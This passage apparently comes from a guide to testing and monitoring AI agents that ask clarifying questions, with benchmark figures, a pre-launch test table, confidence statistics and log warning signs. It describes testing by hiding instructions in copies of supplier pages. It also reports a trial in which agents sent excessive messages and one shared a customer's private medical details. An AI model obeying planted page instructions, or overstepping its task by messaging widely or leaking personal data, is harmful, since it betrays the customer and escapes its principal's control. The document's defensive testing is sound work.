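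Newer models can ask questions and still get the finished work wrong. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 software jobs with incomplete requirements, each based on a real commission worth at least $4,000. The agents could question a simulated client before they started but not afterwards. GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering working software in 67% of jobs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was 6% without questions, 49% with questions and 75% with the full requirements from the start. Depending on the model, the agents also misunderstood 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

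### A test before launch

The shop should test its own agents with the instructions and tools they will use in practice. It can run the tests on copies of its records, with a fake payment program and no outgoing email.

| Test | What the shop does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Removes one fact from each of 40 tasks and leaves 60 complete | The agents ask in the 40 and get on with the 60 |
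| Induced requests | Hides instructions in copies of supplier pages | The attacker's page gains no information or approval |
| Silent principal | Leaves every request unanswered for three days | Each agent carries out its stated default and pays nothing without approval |
| Duplicated reply | Delivers the approval for $120 twice | The payment program pays once |
| Server restart | Stops the server while requests are open | Every question and answer survives |

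The shop first has to check that each missing fact matters. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) does this by running agents on the incomplete task several times. The missing fact is essential if every run fails and harmless if every run succeeds. A question about a harmless one counts against precision. Some tasks should have two missing facts, so that the shop can see whether an agent mixes up the answers.

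When an agent takes no action, testers need to record whether it asked, refused, postponed the work or produced nothing, because only asking counts towards recall.

To test the induced requests, the shop could put a false kettle price that appears nowhere else, such as $16.37, in the manager's file. It can then search the agents' draft emails for that price, but it should also read the drafts in case an agent wrote "under $17". For each attack, the shop should record whether the agent asked, whether anyone answered, and whether the answer reached an email. It should also run each task with a clean copy of the page to see how often the lead agent refuses an honest question.

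Tests should include a long period in which the principal doesn't reply, because an agent can do harm while it waits. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a trial published by the evaluation company Vals AI. Six agents had to recover the cost of a cancelled train journey for a customer who had missed the deadline and said she couldn't answer questions. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 shared private medical details with five organizations, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages. None of the agents got the money back. Researchers intercepted all the messages, ran each model only once, and used a system that kept prompting the agents to continue, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They still suggest that the shop should cap how many messages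 an agent may send while its principal is away.

The restart test should stop the server at three points: before it delivers a question, before it delivers an answer, and after a payment goes out but before the server marks the approval as used. After a stop at the last point, the payment program could pay again when it restarts. It can avoid paying twice by sending the payment company the same reference number on each attempt, if the company rejects repeated numbers.

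### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 induced requests and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
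|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% success rate per attempt can still be unsafe because an attacker can keep trying. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the shop writes ten attacks and runs each 30 times, and repeated runs of an attack always end the same way, it has effectively run only ten trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%. Varying the attack texts, pages and tasks gives better evidence than repeating the same attacks.

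The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The *BrowseSafe++* experiments showed that attacks can succeed far more often once someone revises the failed ones, so the shop should also revise the attacks that fail in its own test.

Precision and recall are uncertain as well. With 40 incomplete tasks, a measured recall of 75% is compatible with a true figure between about 60% and 86%. A rise in measured recall to 80% after a change in instructions could easily be luck.

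The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes a model or its instructions. A newer model isn't always better at asking. In the December HiL-Bench ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32 and the older GPT-5.5 scores 40.

### What to log, and what the warning signs mean

For each request, the server should log the question, the answer, who gave it, the time of each status change, the sources the agent had read, and what the agent did next. It should also log the versions of the model and its instructions. The log will contain prices and customer details, so the agents shouldn't have access to it.

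| Warning sign | Possible causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One agent stops asking | It has crashed, lost its connection or started guessing | Whether it is still finishing tasks |
| All agents stop asking | The server is down | Whether a test question gets through |
| A burst of similar questions | A missing rule, a loop, or the same malicious text | Whether the agents had read the same page |
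| Approvals within seconds | Simple requests, or a manager who isn't reading them | Whether the manager notices a planted bad request |
| More expired requests | Too many questions, muted notifications or short deadlines | Whether the manager opened the requests |
| The same question again after a refusal | An unclear refusal, or an attacker's instructions | What the agent read before it first asked |

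How worrying a silence is depends on how often the agent usually asks questions. If the refund agent asks an average of six a day, at random times, the chance of a day with no questions is about 0.25%. If it averages one a day, the chance is 37%, so a day without questions is little evidence of a fault. Having the agent send a test question with a known answer each morning would reveal a broken connection sooner.

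The shop can compare how long a manager takes to approve a request with how long it takes to read, which was a little over half a minute with the fuller displays in Hossain and colleagues' study. A manager who approves ten large refunds at three seconds each has probably not read the evidence. One quick approval isn't enough to conclude this, since the manager may already know the case.

### When the number of questions falls

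Suppose that a few months after launch, the agents ask 25 questions per 100 tasks instead of 50, and 18 of the 25 are necessary. Precision has risen from 60% to 72%, and the manager has more time. Two very different changes could produce these figures:

| | The manager wrote down more rules | A new model guesses more |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lack information | 20 | 40 |
| Questions asked | 25 | 25 |
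| Necessary questions asked | 18 | 18 |
| Necessary questions missed | 2 | 22 |
| Precision | 72% | 72% |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |

The server's log would contain the same number of questions in both cases. The cases differ in the 75 tasks where no agent asked anything. Someone who checks 20 of those at random should find about six missed questions if the model is guessing, and probably none or one if the manager's rules have helped.

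The checker has to look at how the agent reached its decision as well as at the result, because an agent can get the right result by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least two items still fitted what it knew. A refund agent that guesses the right return policy once may guess wrong on a later request.

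Answering an agent's questions may make people trust its work more, so someone other than the manager who answered them should check the sample against the shop's original records. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reported a planted error in 30% of an AI model's answers when the model had first asked them clarifying questions, compared with 38% when it hadn't.
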